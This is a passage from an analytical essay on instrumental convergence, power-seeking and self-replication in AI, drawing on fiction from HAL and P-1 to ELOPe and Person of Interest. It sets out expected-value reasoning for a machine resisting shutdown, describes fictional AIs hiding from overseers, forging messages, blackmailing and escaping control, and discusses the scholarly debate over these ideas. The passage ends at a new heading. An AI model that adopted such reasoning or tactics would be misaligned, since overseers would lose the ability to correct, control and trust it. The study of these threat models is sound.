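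Suppose an archive has a machine that transcribes old parish registers, and its only goal is for as many pages as possible to be transcribed correctly. It does 1,000 pages a day. It would last 1,000 days and never run out of pages, but the staff plan to switch it off after 100. If it accepts this, it transcribes 100,000 pages. If it tries to disable the switch, it succeeds with probability *q* and transcribes a million pages. If the attempt fails, the staff turn it off at once and it transcribes none. Resisting therefore yields *q* × 1,000,000 pages on average, which is more than 100,000 whenever *q* is above 0.1.

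Now suppose the machine can stop transcribing for ten days to get a second computer, which would double its speed. With *T* days left, it can transcribe *T* thousand pages without the second computer or 2(*T* − 10) thousand with it, so the computer is worth getting if *T* is more than 20. The two goals reinforce each other, because a machine that has disabled its off switch has more time to use whatever it acquires. The same calculation would apply to a machine that baked bread, with loaves in place of pages.

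The calculation also depends on other assumptions. The machine's goal has to extend beyond the moment of switching off, which a goal of finishing today's box would not. (A modest task may still not stop a machine from acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that has made the 32 paperclips it was asked for and keeps acquiring resources to recheck that there really are 32.) The machine must also understand the switch and have some chance of defeating it. Resources must be worth the effort of getting them, and Bostrom concedes that they may not be for a machine with limited technology or rivals of similar power.

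Whether the machine has a reason to resist being switched off also depends on the staff's plans. If they intend to replace it with one that has the same goal and is twice as fast, switching it off should serve that goal, which is to get pages transcribed, no matter which machine does it. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than survival for software that can copy itself.

### The objection and the reply

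The largest assumption is that the machine cares about nothing except pages. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore seize it. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also value other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe also requires an agent that would permanently disempower humanity to gain power, which is a much stronger claim than that an agent would sometimes seek power.

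Suppose the machine in the archive dislikes defying the staff as much as losing *W* pages. With a 50 per cent chance of success, it resists only if 500,000 − *W* is greater than 100,000, so *W* must be below 400,000. The convergence argument gives no figure for *W*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the idea of a single overriding goal fits neither people nor language models, which behave differently in different contexts.

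Thorstad discusses a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most ways of assigning rewards to the states a machine could be in, keeping more options open is the better choice. Being switched off leaves only one option, so most machines should avoid it. In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can move between but never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most machines would enter Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting options is a poor way to predict what a machine will do.

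Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, had already answered an earlier round of this criticism. Tarsney assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, on several definitions of power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes. But many positions cannot be ranked by power, because no single measure suits every agent. An agent that likes most outcomes will want protection against the few bad ones, while one that dislikes most of them will want a better chance of the few good ones. The prediction becomes much stronger when near-absolute power is within reach, because the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive whatever the agent wants.

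Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to power. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than a taste for it. This is fair, but developers choose how to train their systems, and Tarsney leaves open how well they can instil the values they want. Thorstad is more hopeful, partly because a language model, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, refused for sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act with real tools. The disagreement is therefore largely about how big *W* will be and how reliably training can produce it. The argument shows that a machine with an innocent task can have a reason to resist, but not how often it will act on that reason.

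### Which machines need malice

Film-makers tend to put great power within their machines' reach, which is the situation where Tarsney's prediction is strongest. Colossus, Asimov's Machines and WOPR need no hatred to behave as they do. The launch codes are a clear instrumental goal for WOPR, because it cannot win the war without them. It does not have to protect itself, because the engineers have already made it too dangerous to unplug.

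HAL's murders can also be explained without a breakdown. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," it tells Bowman, which is close to Omohundro's sentence about chess. But HAL reports the faulty antenna before anyone has threatened to disconnect it, so self-preservation cannot explain that first mistake. Clarke attributes it to contradictory orders, and Kubrick to an emotional crisis.

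Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the serious danger from AI is indifference, and dismisses Skynet as a malevolent fantasy, in contrast to the "subtler and more rational" machines of *2001* and *Ex Machina*. This seems right about the robots that hunt down survivors, but unfair to the Skynet of *Terminator 2*, which acts after people try to turn it off. It needs to understand that it can be switched off, but it does not need an inner life. Its plan is less convincing, because a nuclear war would wreck the power stations and factories a computer depends on. Colossus achieves more with a few missiles.

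Ava in *Ex Machina* fits the argument best. Nathan gave her one way out, through Caleb, and everything she does brings her closer to escaping. Because Caleb knows what she is and could tell people, indifference would be enough to explain why she abandons him, though it looks cruel. The film leaves open whether she feels anything for him.

AM does not fit this pattern at all, because keeping five people alive for more than a century to hurt them would waste resources unless the machine wanted them hurt. Clarke's story about a telephone network depends just as heavily on the machine's awakening, since nobody had given the network a goal.

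### How the stories end

Bowman gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock, without a helmet, and pulls out HAL's memory modules one by one while it pleads with him and then sings "Daisy Bell". *2001*, an essay on the University of Southern California's Scalar platform, observes that human and computer trade places here, because Bowman works almost silently, as HAL did when it killed the crew. Bowman can shut HAL down because the HAL that runs the ship occupies one small room on board, and because he survives to reach it. Mission Control has HAL 9000 computers on Earth, but none takes over the ship. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's creator restarts it and tells it that helping a new crew to escape may destroy it, and it helps them anyway. This HAL evidently values *W* highly, and the sequel blames the murders mostly on the people who ordered it to lie.

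Television writers of the 1960s preferred to defeat machines with paradox. In "The Changeling", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, the space probe Nomad destroys anything imperfect, then destroys itself when Captain Kirk points out its error in mistaking him for its creator. This ending offers hope that people could stop a machine by arguing with it, but this works only if the machine applies one rule without weighing it against anything else. A real computer asked to divide zero by zero can record that the result is not a number and carry on. In Clarke's story, by contrast, conflicting orders make HAL more dangerous.

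In *WarGames*, WOPR's designer and David get it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game is a draw. WOPR then simulates all its nuclear war scenarios, finds that nobody wins any of them, and gives up the missiles, remarking that "the only winning move is not to play". The humans regain control only because WOPR returns it. WOPR has learned only that its goal is out of reach, though audiences can take this as the machine learning wisdom. If one of the scenarios had produced a narrow victory, the same reasoning would have led it to launch.

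Colossus and AM never return control, and their stories imply that people should have objected before handing it over. The outcome is less final in the *Terminator* films. In Reese's future, people defeat Skynet, but only after a nuclear war and decades of fighting, and Skynet responds by sending a killer back in time to undo their victory. *Ex Machina* ends with Ava in a city crowd. She rules nobody, but Nathan is dead and Caleb is locked in the house, so no one around her knows there is a machine to switch off.

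## How fictional machines get hardware, money and human helpers

Most fictional computers can't walk away as Ava does from Nathan's house, and few start with an arsenal as Colossus does. A program without a body or weapons has to get computing power, money and helpers through the ordinary business of the people around it. Novelists have worked this out more carefully than film-makers, perhaps because routine purchasing is hard to make interesting on screen. In the three most detailed versions, a computer wins over its company's board, a program steals the use of mainframes across North America, and an email service uses forgery to get thousands of servers.

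### HARLIE and the board of directors

HARLIE, the computer in David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), may be switched off because it costs too much. A company called Human Analogue Computers designed it to be the first self-aware computer. It produces strange poetry and asks David Auberson, the psychologist in charge of it, what the purpose of human existence is. According to Novotny's *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), Carl Elzer, a new director, and a chairman known only as Dorne want to sell HARLIE for parts. They tell Auberson to show that it can turn a profit, but they have already decided to switch it off.

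HARLIE begins with a line to the outside world and a keeper, Auberson, who is fond of it. It first gains the use of other people's computers, which Auberson discovers it has been reprogramming from the laboratory. (The 1972 edition also contains one of the earliest computer viruses in fiction, a program that dials telephone numbers at random until another computer answers.) It then gains allies by corresponding secretly with Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose invention made HARLIE possible, and by playing matchmaker between Auberson and Annie Stimson, Dorne's executive secretary. Novotny takes the matchmaking as a sign that HARLIE wants Auberson to notice what it is doing. The match also gives Auberson, HARLIE's chief defender, a friend in the chairman's office, perhaps by design.

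HARLIE responds to the demand for a profit by having the company's printers turn out 180,000 feet of specifications for a new product. The G.O.D., or Graphic Omniscient Device, would give HARLIE access to all knowledge so that it could solve humanity's problems. If the specifications are on ordinary computer paper, with 11-inch sheets, they fill about 196,000 sheets. Someone reading one sheet a minute for eight hours a day would need about 409 days to finish. The directors therefore have to decide on the biggest investment in the company's history without being able to check the specifications, and HARLIE is the only adviser who knows the whole design.

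Auberson expects to lose at the board meeting, but Kroft, a major shareholder, bullies the directors into approving the G.O.D. Auberson and his colleagues learn only afterwards that the device will mainly be useful to HARLIE. HARLIE was about to lose its funding because it cost so much, and it has now persuaded its owners to build something far more expensive. Its own position is presumably much safer too, because the company has put its money into the G.O.D. and can hardly sell off the one computer that understands it.

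Kroft helps HARLIE knowingly, at least in part. Auberson helps without understanding what he is arguing for, despite warnings. Gauthier, in *Book Review*, a blog essay on Gerrold's revised edition, notes Auberson's anger when HARLIE resorts to blackmail. Auberson still speaks up for the machine. Gauthier concludes that HARLIE is after "the power to choose what services shall be provided", and that Elzer is right to be suspicious, though for the wrong reasons. This seems fair, since Elzer, whom Gerrold wrote as a greedy villain, still comes closest to acting as the company's auditor.

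The best moment to stop HARLIE comes when Auberson finds out about the outside computers. He and Don Handley, the design engineer, worry that HARLIE may really be out of control, and the directors would have needed little more than that to shut HARLIE down. Auberson would then have lost his project and something close to a son.

### P-1 and the stolen mainframes

In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), the program P-1 at first takes over computers without anyone's approval. In 1974 Gregory Burgess, a drifting student at the University of Waterloo in Canada, becomes hooked on the university's IBM mainframe and starts trying to break into its supervisor, the program that controls everything else on the computer. Kirkus Reviews (1977) compares the supervisor to a bank vault and P-1 to a passkey that opens every bank in town. Greg's program follows telephone links to other computers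 and tries to break into each of them. It records failed attempts, and when one succeeds, it installs a copy of itself on that computer with everything it has learned so far.

The operators notice the first version, and the university expels Greg. He rents time on commercial computers, teaches the program to hide, and tries again. The new version takes over 114 systems on its first day. Greg panics and sends a second program to kill it. P-1 stops answering him, so he assumes it is dead.

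Someone could have stopped the program at that point. If Greg had warned the people who ran the infected computers, they could have cut their telephone links and reloaded clean software. But he would have had to confess that the program was his, and according to Kirkus Reviews he is desperate to scuttle it before anyone recognises his work.

Three years later P-1 contacts Greg, who is now a programmer in the United States. It can converse in English, and it has taken over nearly every computer in the country, about 20,000 mainframes with 5,800 megabytes of memory between them, or less than 0.3 megabytes each. Even a top university machine of the period had only about 3 megabytes, according to The PorPor Books Blog's *Book Review* (2011). At 114 systems a day, P-1 would have needed only 175 days to reach 20,000, so it has probably been short of new computers to steal for most of the three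 years. It can only steal memory that somebody has already bought, so to get more it needs people to make some.

So P-1 turns from stealing computers to funding new hardware. It arranges grant money for Greg to work full time on Crysto, an experimental kind of storage it has heard of. Greg and his wife, Linda, start a company and recruit Crysto's inventor, Dr Hundley, to build a four-gigabyte unit. The unit would hold about 70 per cent as much as all 20,000 stolen mainframes, and P-1 could run inside it without waiting for telephone lines. P-1 also wants a safe place for the unit. It has in mind Pi-Delta, a secret defence computing centre that can run for long periods without outside supplies, but it has not managed to break in.

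The government lets P-1 into Pi-Delta. Burke, a Navy investigator, traces the attempted break-in to Greg and threatens him with prison. Greg and Hundley then go to Pi-Delta and persuade P-1 to serve as the site's security monitor. P-1 decides that Burke is dangerous and alters an air traffic controller's screen, so that the controller gives bad instructions and Burke's plane crashes. When the military decides to destroy P-1, the military knows exactly where to attack. Soldiers knock down the antennas through which P-1 is trying to escape. They also kill Greg, and P-1 blows up the building with everyone in it.

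P-1's move into one fortified site is a mistake. It was nearly impossible to remove while it was spread thinly over thousands of ordinary computers, and that earlier spread seems to save it. Months later, Linda types its name on a terminal at Waterloo, and it answers in Pig Latin.

P-1 tells Greg that he programmed it to look for more computers and avoid detection, and that these instructions were close enough to hunger and fear for a mind with its own wishes to develop around them. Omohundro's chess robot has to work out that resources and survival would help it win at chess, whereas Greg programmed P-1 to seek both because they were useful features for a hacking tool.

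*BYTE*, a computer magazine, complained in 1981 that no mainframe of the 1970s could have supported an intelligence like P-1, and suggested that Ryan should have set the book in the 1990s. That is a reasonable objection to P-1's mind, but its method of spreading was close to practical. Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* describes the novel as an elaboration of Creeper, a real program of the early 1970s that moved between computers on the ARPANET and printed a taunting message. The review also says that the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988, put Ryan's methods into practice. The Morris worm is the better comparison. Creeper made no attempt to hide and could reach only a couple of dozen computers, while the Morris worm guessed passwords, exploited known flaws and escaped the control of its author, a graduate student, much as P-1 escapes Greg's.

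### ELOPe and the forged email

In William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011), the machine can at first only edit email. It is called ELOPe (Email Language Optimization Project), and it belongs to a thinly disguised Google. It analyzes a person's past correspondence and suggests wording that will persuade that person. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), on the programmer John Walker's website, it works in tests even on members of the project, who know that the software has altered what they are reading. But ELOPe uses so much computing power that Gary Mitchell, the executive in charge of email, fears his service will become unreliable. He tells the team to reduce the load or lose the servers.

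David Ryan, the lead developer, cannot make ELOPe run faster, so in a single night he gives it access to all the company's internal mail and permission to rewrite messages silently, with the goal of defending and advancing the ELOPe project. Only David knows he has handed over this control. In the argument about instrumental goals, a machine must first discover that survival and resources would be useful, but ELOPe skips this step because David has made securing them its task.

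Soon the project has 5,000 extra servers, diverted from other divisions. Hertling's own synopsis of *Avogadro Corp* adds that David's team is thrilled at first to receive them, along with more programmers. Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, describes what follows from a security professional's point of view. ELOPe persuades developers to connect it to more of the company's systems, which lets it read chat messages and listen to telephone calls. It issues fake press releases that influence other companies and even countries. It also raises the company's revenue, so there is money for the computing it wants. People who look too closely lose access to their accounts or end up chasing false leads. Someone orders expensive upgrades for the company's offshore data centres, which float on barges, and robots arrive to guard the hardware.

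Hardly any of the helpers know that they are helping. Hertling describes one trick in *The Last Firewall*, a set of blog posts named after a later novel. ELOPe waits until a manager is about to go on holiday, then sends a colleague a message in the manager's name, explaining a decision and asking the colleague to handle any questions. It tells everyone else that the decision is final and that questions should go to the colleague. The colleague is a real person who believes the message, and the manager, the only one who could deny it, is away.

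ELOPe can forge decisions on this scale because most people at Avogadro would check an email by sending another email, which ELOPe can also rewrite. Otherwise the forgery ought to fail. If each forged decision had an independent 1 per cent chance of making somebody check with the supposed sender, the probability that nobody checked any of *n* decisions would be 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37 per cent for a hundred decisions and below 1 per cent for five hundred. Hertling had worked for years with colleagues he dealt with almost entirely by email and telephone, and found that people worked within whatever decisions a manager sent round. Some Google employees who read the novel objected that their own company settled far more in face-to-face meetings.

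Gene Keyes, who catches ELOPe, distrusts computers. He works among piles of printouts because, as he puts it, "paper doesn't change". ELOPe can forge instructions to spend money, but it can't alter the records he has already printed. Alone in the building during the two-week Christmas shutdown, Keyes finds one discrepancy after another and assembles the evidence for senior management.

David could have stopped ELOPe earlier by admitting what he had done when the servers arrived, but like Greg Burgess, he would have had to report himself. By the time the company acts, ELOPe has defences, and it survives. According to Fourmilab, the sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012), takes place ten years later, when ELOPe has become a largely benign influence whose existence is still a secret. ELOPe runs its own data centres as a separate company, and Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United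 States, doubtless with ELOPe's help.

Fourmilab compares ELOPe with Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and thinks that whether ELOPe is conscious makes little difference to what it can do. Howitt calls ELOPe self-aware, but likes the novel's focus on how easily people can be fooled into working for a machine.

Hertling, who had the idea in 2009, took most of the equipment from real products and plans. Google had filed a patent application for floating data centres in 2007. Services that fetched web pages by email had existed since at least 1998, and one of them would let a program confined to email use the whole web. But Hertling labelled the persuasion as made up. Jacob Perkins, a technologist Hertling quotes, thought ELOPe would need a separate language model for each cluster of similar people on each topic. A thousand topics with fifty clusters each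 would mean 50,000 models, which explains why ELOPe needs so many servers. Large language models have since made the persuasion the least far-fetched part of the book, because one model can adapt its wording to a reader whose earlier messages it has seen.

### A house, a crew and some shell companies

In *Demon Seed* (1977), Donald Cammell's film of a Dean Koontz novel, a computer takes over a house. Proteus IV, a research machine, finds a treatment for leukaemia within days but objects to its next assignment, helping to mine the sea floor. It asks its designer, Alex Harris, for a terminal of its own so that it can study people. Harris refuses, but does not disconnect the terminal in the basement of the home he recently moved out of. With no willing human helper, Proteus uses that terminal to control the automatic doors, the cameras and a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. It imprisons Harris's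 wife, Susan, and forces her to carry its child. When a colleague calls at the house, Proteus shows him a synthetic image of Susan to send him away.

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute hires people to help it merge with a second AI. Both belong to a rich family, the Tessier-Ashpools, whose hardware limits what Wintermute can become. Wintermute first reaches Corto, a shattered former soldier, through a computerised treatment programme in a psychiatric hospital, and builds a new personality for him called Armitage. Through Armitage, who has a body, a bank account and a plausible manner, it recruits Case, a hacker whose former employers damaged his nervous system. Armitage pays for the repair, but the surgeons also leave sacs of poison in Case's blood vessels, which will dissolve and undo the repair unless he finishes the job.

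In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, an international police force named after Alan Turing exists to stop AIs like Wintermute from expanding their own capabilities. Its officers arrest Case, a hacker working for Wintermute, but Wintermute kills them with gardening robots. It still needs human help to free itself, because a person has to speak a password that it cannot know.

The machine in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) is the least intelligent of the group, able to follow little more than yes and no on the telephone. It is a set of programs that Matthew Sobol, a dying game designer, leaves on the internet to watch the news for his obituary. When the obituary appears, the programs arrange the deaths of two of his former programmers and begin to recruit. They find talented and resentful people through Sobol's online games, test them, and offer them money and rank. The Daemon also infiltrates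 companies' computer systems and threatens to destroy their data if anyone tries to remove it, so managers end up protecting and paying for it. The authorities have a chance to act before it spreads through business, but they blame the detective on the case and publicly call the Daemon a hoax. Hertling admired the novel for showing how a computer can manipulate the world around it. The PorPor Books Blog calls P-1 the Daemon's spiritual predecessor. The two spread in similar ways, but P-1 has goals of its own, while the Daemon only carries out Sobol's instructions.

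In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016), an AI hires people to restore its memory without telling them what they are doing. Harold Finch builds the AI, a surveillance system called the Machine, for the US government, and makes it delete its memories every night because he fears what it might become. The Machine invents a businessman named Ernest Thornhill and sets up a company in his name. It prints its memory as code before midnight each day, and the company's clerks type the code back in the next morning. The code means nothing to the clerks, who think they have a dull office job. By the time Finch reaches the government site that should hold the Machine's servers, it has had them moved elsewhere.

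Finch had tried to stop the Machine from growing in the only way he trusted, but he had not anticipated that it could use data entry to get around him. The series mostly treats this as fortunate, since the Machine is gentler than its rival, Samaritan, which has government and corporate backers. *KLAATU YOU (41)* (Weidenbaum, 2020) calls the series essentially fan fiction about *Colossus*, except that its two computers fight, while Colossus and Guardian join forces. Each machine in the series needs companies and staff partly because its rival has them, a motive that *Colossus* leaves out.

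### From the mainframe to the company account

| Work | Technology | Main channel | First gain | Missed chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When HARLIE Was One* | Company mainframe | Persuasion, then a board vote | Use of outside computers | Auberson finds it reprogramming them |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* | Mainframes on telephone lines | Theft of computing time, then grants | 114 systems in a day | Greg could warn the operators |
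| *Demon Seed* | Automated house | Theft of a terminal, then force | A basement terminal | Harris refuses it one but leaves another on |
| *Neuromancer* | Global data network | Payment and poison | A rebuilt ex-soldier | Police arrest Case |
| *Daemon* | Web, online games | Payment and extortion | Two deaths, then recruits | Authorities call it a hoax |
| *Avogadro Corp* | Webmail, pooled servers | Forged messages and purchase orders | 5,000 servers | David could confess |
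| *Person of Interest* | Cameras, shell companies | Wages | Clerks who restore its memory | Finch overlooks data entry |

The ways fictional machines get resources follow the technology of the time fairly closely. In 1972 a big computer was a capital investment, so a machine needed a board of directors to approve a bigger one. Once computers shared telephone lines, a program could use other people's computers without permission. By the time Hertling was writing, large internet companies kept servers in a common pool and could move thousands of them between projects without building anything, so a believable email was enough to start a transfer.

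The change also makes the machines harder to stop. HARLIE needs one enormous decision, and its opponents know about it in advance and meet to discuss it. They lose, but they have a real opportunity to refuse. ELOPe relies on hundreds of small decisions by people who each see only one and have no reason to talk to each other about them. Even a careful employee would not find any of the requests alarming, since the company routinely moves servers and hires contractors.

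Seven stories chosen because they deal with the subject cannot establish a trend, and the progression over time is not perfect. Gibson had a machine paying wages in 1984, long before Hertling went back to internal purchase orders, and HARLIE was already tampering with outside computers in 1972. Writers' jobs also shaped what they imagined: Ryan, a troubleshooter in the computer industry, wrote about break-ins, while Hertling, who worked at Hewlett-Packard, wrote about office email.

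Each channel has its own weakness. Stolen computing time is free but limited, as P-1 finds. Forgery works until someone checks by a route the machine does not control. Wages can buy almost anything, but the payments leave records, and employees do only what they are willing to do. Persuasion is the slowest, but the people it wins over may keep defending the machine after they learn what it has done, as Auberson does. Kirkus Reviews found P-1 "outrageously fetching", and Greg dies trying to protect it.

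The machines also depend on their helpers for longer than one might expect. Colossus needs people to build its complex on Crete, P-1 needs Hundley to make its memory, and Wintermute needs someone to say a word aloud. Proteus comes closest to doing without people, but its workshop is a single basement, and none of the seven has self-replicating factories. If the helpers stopped work, most of these machines could keep running for a while, but they would have nobody to replace failed parts.

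## Machines that copy, build and improve themselves

A machine that could build another like itself would need materials and energy, but no human help. Writers took up this idea in the 1950s, a few years after John von Neumann worked out how such a machine could be organised.

### The machine and its tape

Von Neumann wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific problems, and he looked to living things because their descendants can become more complex than they are. He wanted a machine that could pass on changes to its offspring, not one that only copied itself. A crystal makes more crystal without getting any more complicated, as Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out.

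*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, explains how von Neumann had worked out by 1948 how a machine could copy itself. His machine has a builder, a copier, a controller and a tape that carries a coded description of the other three. The builder reads the tape as instructions and makes a second builder, copier and controller out of loose parts. The copier duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't need to include a description of itself, which would have to include a further description, and so on forever. The controller runs both steps, gives the new tape to the new machine and starts it.

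The tape also makes evolution possible. A mistake in copying it passes to the offspring and all its descendants, but damage to the machine itself, such as a falling rock bending the builder's arm, is not inherited. The tape can describe other equipment too, so a machine that reproduces could also be a factory.

When von Neumann died in 1957, he had finished a detailed design only for a machine that exists on a grid of squares. Arthur Burks completed von Neumann's book, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). One machine with its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time. The first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared in Pesavento's *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995). The design leaves out fuel and repair and assumes a supply of loose parts, three subjects that fiction writers gave much attention to.

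### Twenty doublings

Suppose one machine builds a copy of itself in a month, and every copy does the same. After 10 months there are 1,024 machines, and after 20 months there are 1,048,576, half of which were built in the last month. Someone who first notices the problem when the machines have reached 1 per cent of that total has less than seven months before they reach all of it.

Now suppose each machine contains 10 kilograms of metal and the machines are on an island with 1,000 tonnes of it. That is enough for 100,000 machines, so the metal runs out in the seventeenth month. A second island with the same amount of metal would extend the doubling by only one month. Energy also limits the number of machines. If each one needs 10 square metres of sunlight, a square kilometre of ground supports 100,000.

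Biologists often describe this kind of growth with the logistic equation, d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of machines, *r* is their rate of copying and *K* is the largest number that the materials or energy can support. Growth is nearly exponential while *N* is small. When *N* reaches half of *K*, each machine is copying itself at half its original rate, and at *K* the growth stops. Transport can slow growth much earlier. Once the machines in the middle have used up everything around them, only those at the edge can build, and the colony's area grows with the square of the elapsed time.

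If nothing limited its copying, a one-kilogram machine and its descendants would outweigh the Earth after 83 doublings. A writer's most important decision is therefore what the machines can use as raw material.

### Good's explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, describes growth in machines' ability rather than their number. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could presumably design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

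Good added a condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes the condition, but the collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* on organism.earth ends the sentence before it. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so it was not mainly a warning. He expected one before the end of the twentieth century. By 1998 he suspected that the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

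A machine could be better than people at design and still find each improvement harder than the last, so Gizmodo is too generous in calling Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof". Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to the machine's ability, and each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the machine never gains more than 20 points. If *r* is 1, every redesign adds 10 points. If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth redesign alone adds more than 1,000. Good's argument works only if *r* stays above 1 for a long time, or if each redesign takes much less time than the last. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats Good's idea as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence and calls it an open problem.

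### Machines that build machines

In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), United Nations forces have almost lost a war to the Soviet Union when they release the claws, metal spheres with spinning blades that hunt people by their warmth. Automatic factories deep underground make the claws, and people keep away because a claw will kill anyone who isn't wearing a protective radiation tab. The factories then start designing new types by themselves. One type looks like a wounded soldier on a crutch, and another looks like a small boy with a teddy bear. Soldiers take pity on them, and once one is inside a bunker, it lets in the rest. The new types are lined with lead, so the tabs don't work against them.

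The claws are still doing what people built them to do, which is find and kill human beings. Their designs undergo selection because some get past the defences and others do not, though Dick never explains how information about which ones worked reaches the factories. Major Hendricks, an American officer, wonders whether the claws are the species that will replace humanity. A Polish soldier tells him that they are "machines with a job". Hendricks later gives his only rocket, and the signal for the base on the Moon, to a young woman called Tasso. Then he sees several identical Tassos walking towards him. Tasso is a claw, and she carries a bomb that one of the factories designed to destroy other types of claw. Hendricks takes some comfort from the bomb as he dies, since competition among the claws is the only thing in the story that might hold them back.

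Dick gave more attention to materials in "Autofac" (1955). A worldwide network of automatic factories keeps delivering food, clothes and razor blades after the war that made it necessary. The survivors want to run industry themselves, but the factories will shut down only when someone else produces the same goods, and nobody else can start because the network has all the equipment. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but the network as a whole has no limit and has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

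The survivors collect every scrap of tungsten they can find and pile it where the territories of the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories overlap. Both factories are short of the metal, and they fight over the pile, bring in allies and stop all deliveries to people. More than a year later, the local factory at Kansas City is a ruin and the survivors are farming with handmade tools. But machinery on the factory's lowest level still runs and shoots capsules into the sky. One that landed nearby contains machines smaller than ants, which are building a miniature factory.

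History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* suggests that von Neumann's theory may have influenced "Autofac". That is possible, but Dick's agent received the manuscript in October 1954, before John Kemeny's popular magazine article on the theory came out in 1955. Dick later explained the story differently, as a guess that fully automated factories might develop something like a living thing's instinct for survival.

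Selection among self-copying machines is the central idea of "Crabs on the Island" (1958), by the Soviet physicist Anatoly Dneprov. Cookling, an engineer, and the narrator, Bud, land on a desert island with ten crates, and their ship is due in three weeks. They leave piles of metal around the island and release one small crab-shaped machine, which runs on sunlight and builds copies of itself. By the next morning there are two. If their number doubled every night, there would be about two million crabs after three weeks, but the metal runs out long before that.

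Cookling has planned for this shortage as part of what Larque Press (2018) calls a Darwinian experiment. The crabs copy themselves imperfectly, so some are better than others at breaking up their rivals for parts when they start to do so. Cookling hopes to breed a weapon that can strip an enemy army of its metal. But the crabs that multiply are the ones that win fights over scrap, and these tend to be big. One of them kills Cookling for the metal in his teeth.

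Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in 1963, are robot warships the size of fortresses. A now-extinct race built them for a war and ordered them to destroy life, which they have continued to do across the galaxy. They mine asteroids and planets, repair themselves and build more warships. They use the random decay of atoms when choosing tactics, so that no opponent can predict them. This is a kind of variation, but a Berserker does not pass it on to the warships it builds. Human fleets are the main obstacle to their spread.

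In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship crew lands on a planet where the only thing resembling life on dry land is clouds of tiny metal flies. The ship's biologist thinks an alien ship landed there millions of years ago and that its robots outlived their makers and competed for energy. Large, clever machines needed a lot of it, and the flies, which needed only a little sunlight, outlasted them. A single fly is harmless, but a large enough swarm produces a magnetic field that wipes human and electronic memories. The crew sends out its most powerful machine, armed with antimatter, and the flies scramble its brain so that it turns on the crew. In Lem's story, selection makes the machines less intelligent, an idea few other writers in the genre have tried.

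### Copies that need no metal

A program can reproduce without factories, using only memory and computing time on existing machines. Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper in 1971 as an experiment. The original only moved between computers, but his colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that left copies behind, and a second program, Reaper, that found and deleted them. At most 28 ARPANET computers could run Creeper, so five doublings would have been enough to reach them all. Tomlinson also needed the operators' permission to run it.

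A program could be a nuisance without spreading to other computers. In the early 1970s Alan Davis, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, wrote one that took all the free disk space on a shared computer and always kept a copy of itself running. When an administrator deleted the program, the copy made another before he had left the room, and only restarting the computer got rid of it.

John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) named such programs "worms". Its hero, Nick Haflinger, is on the run from a secret government school for gifted children. He releases a worm into the network that runs American life, and it publishes the secrets of officials and companies. If someone deletes one part of the worm, the other parts replace it, so the government could stop it only by shutting down the network. To the government, the worm is a runaway machine, but it does exactly what Haflinger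 wants. He has even limited its size so that it won't clog the network. By contrast, P-1, which appeared two years later, escapes the control of its author, who would prefer it to stop.

Real programs of the period fell somewhere between the two. In 1975 John Walker, a programmer whose Fourmilab website later carried a review of *Avogadro Corp*, wrote a guessing game called ANIMAL that copied itself into every directory its players could use. He designed it to do no damage, and it spread between companies on shared tapes until an operating system update happened to stop it. Researchers at Xerox borrowed Brunner's word "worm" for programs that spread across idle office computers to share out work. They left a small worm running one night and came back to find crashed machines all over the building. They had prepared a command to kill it.

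None of these programs evolved, because digital copying is usually accurate and a random error is much more likely to break a program than to improve it.

### Growing by becoming cleverer

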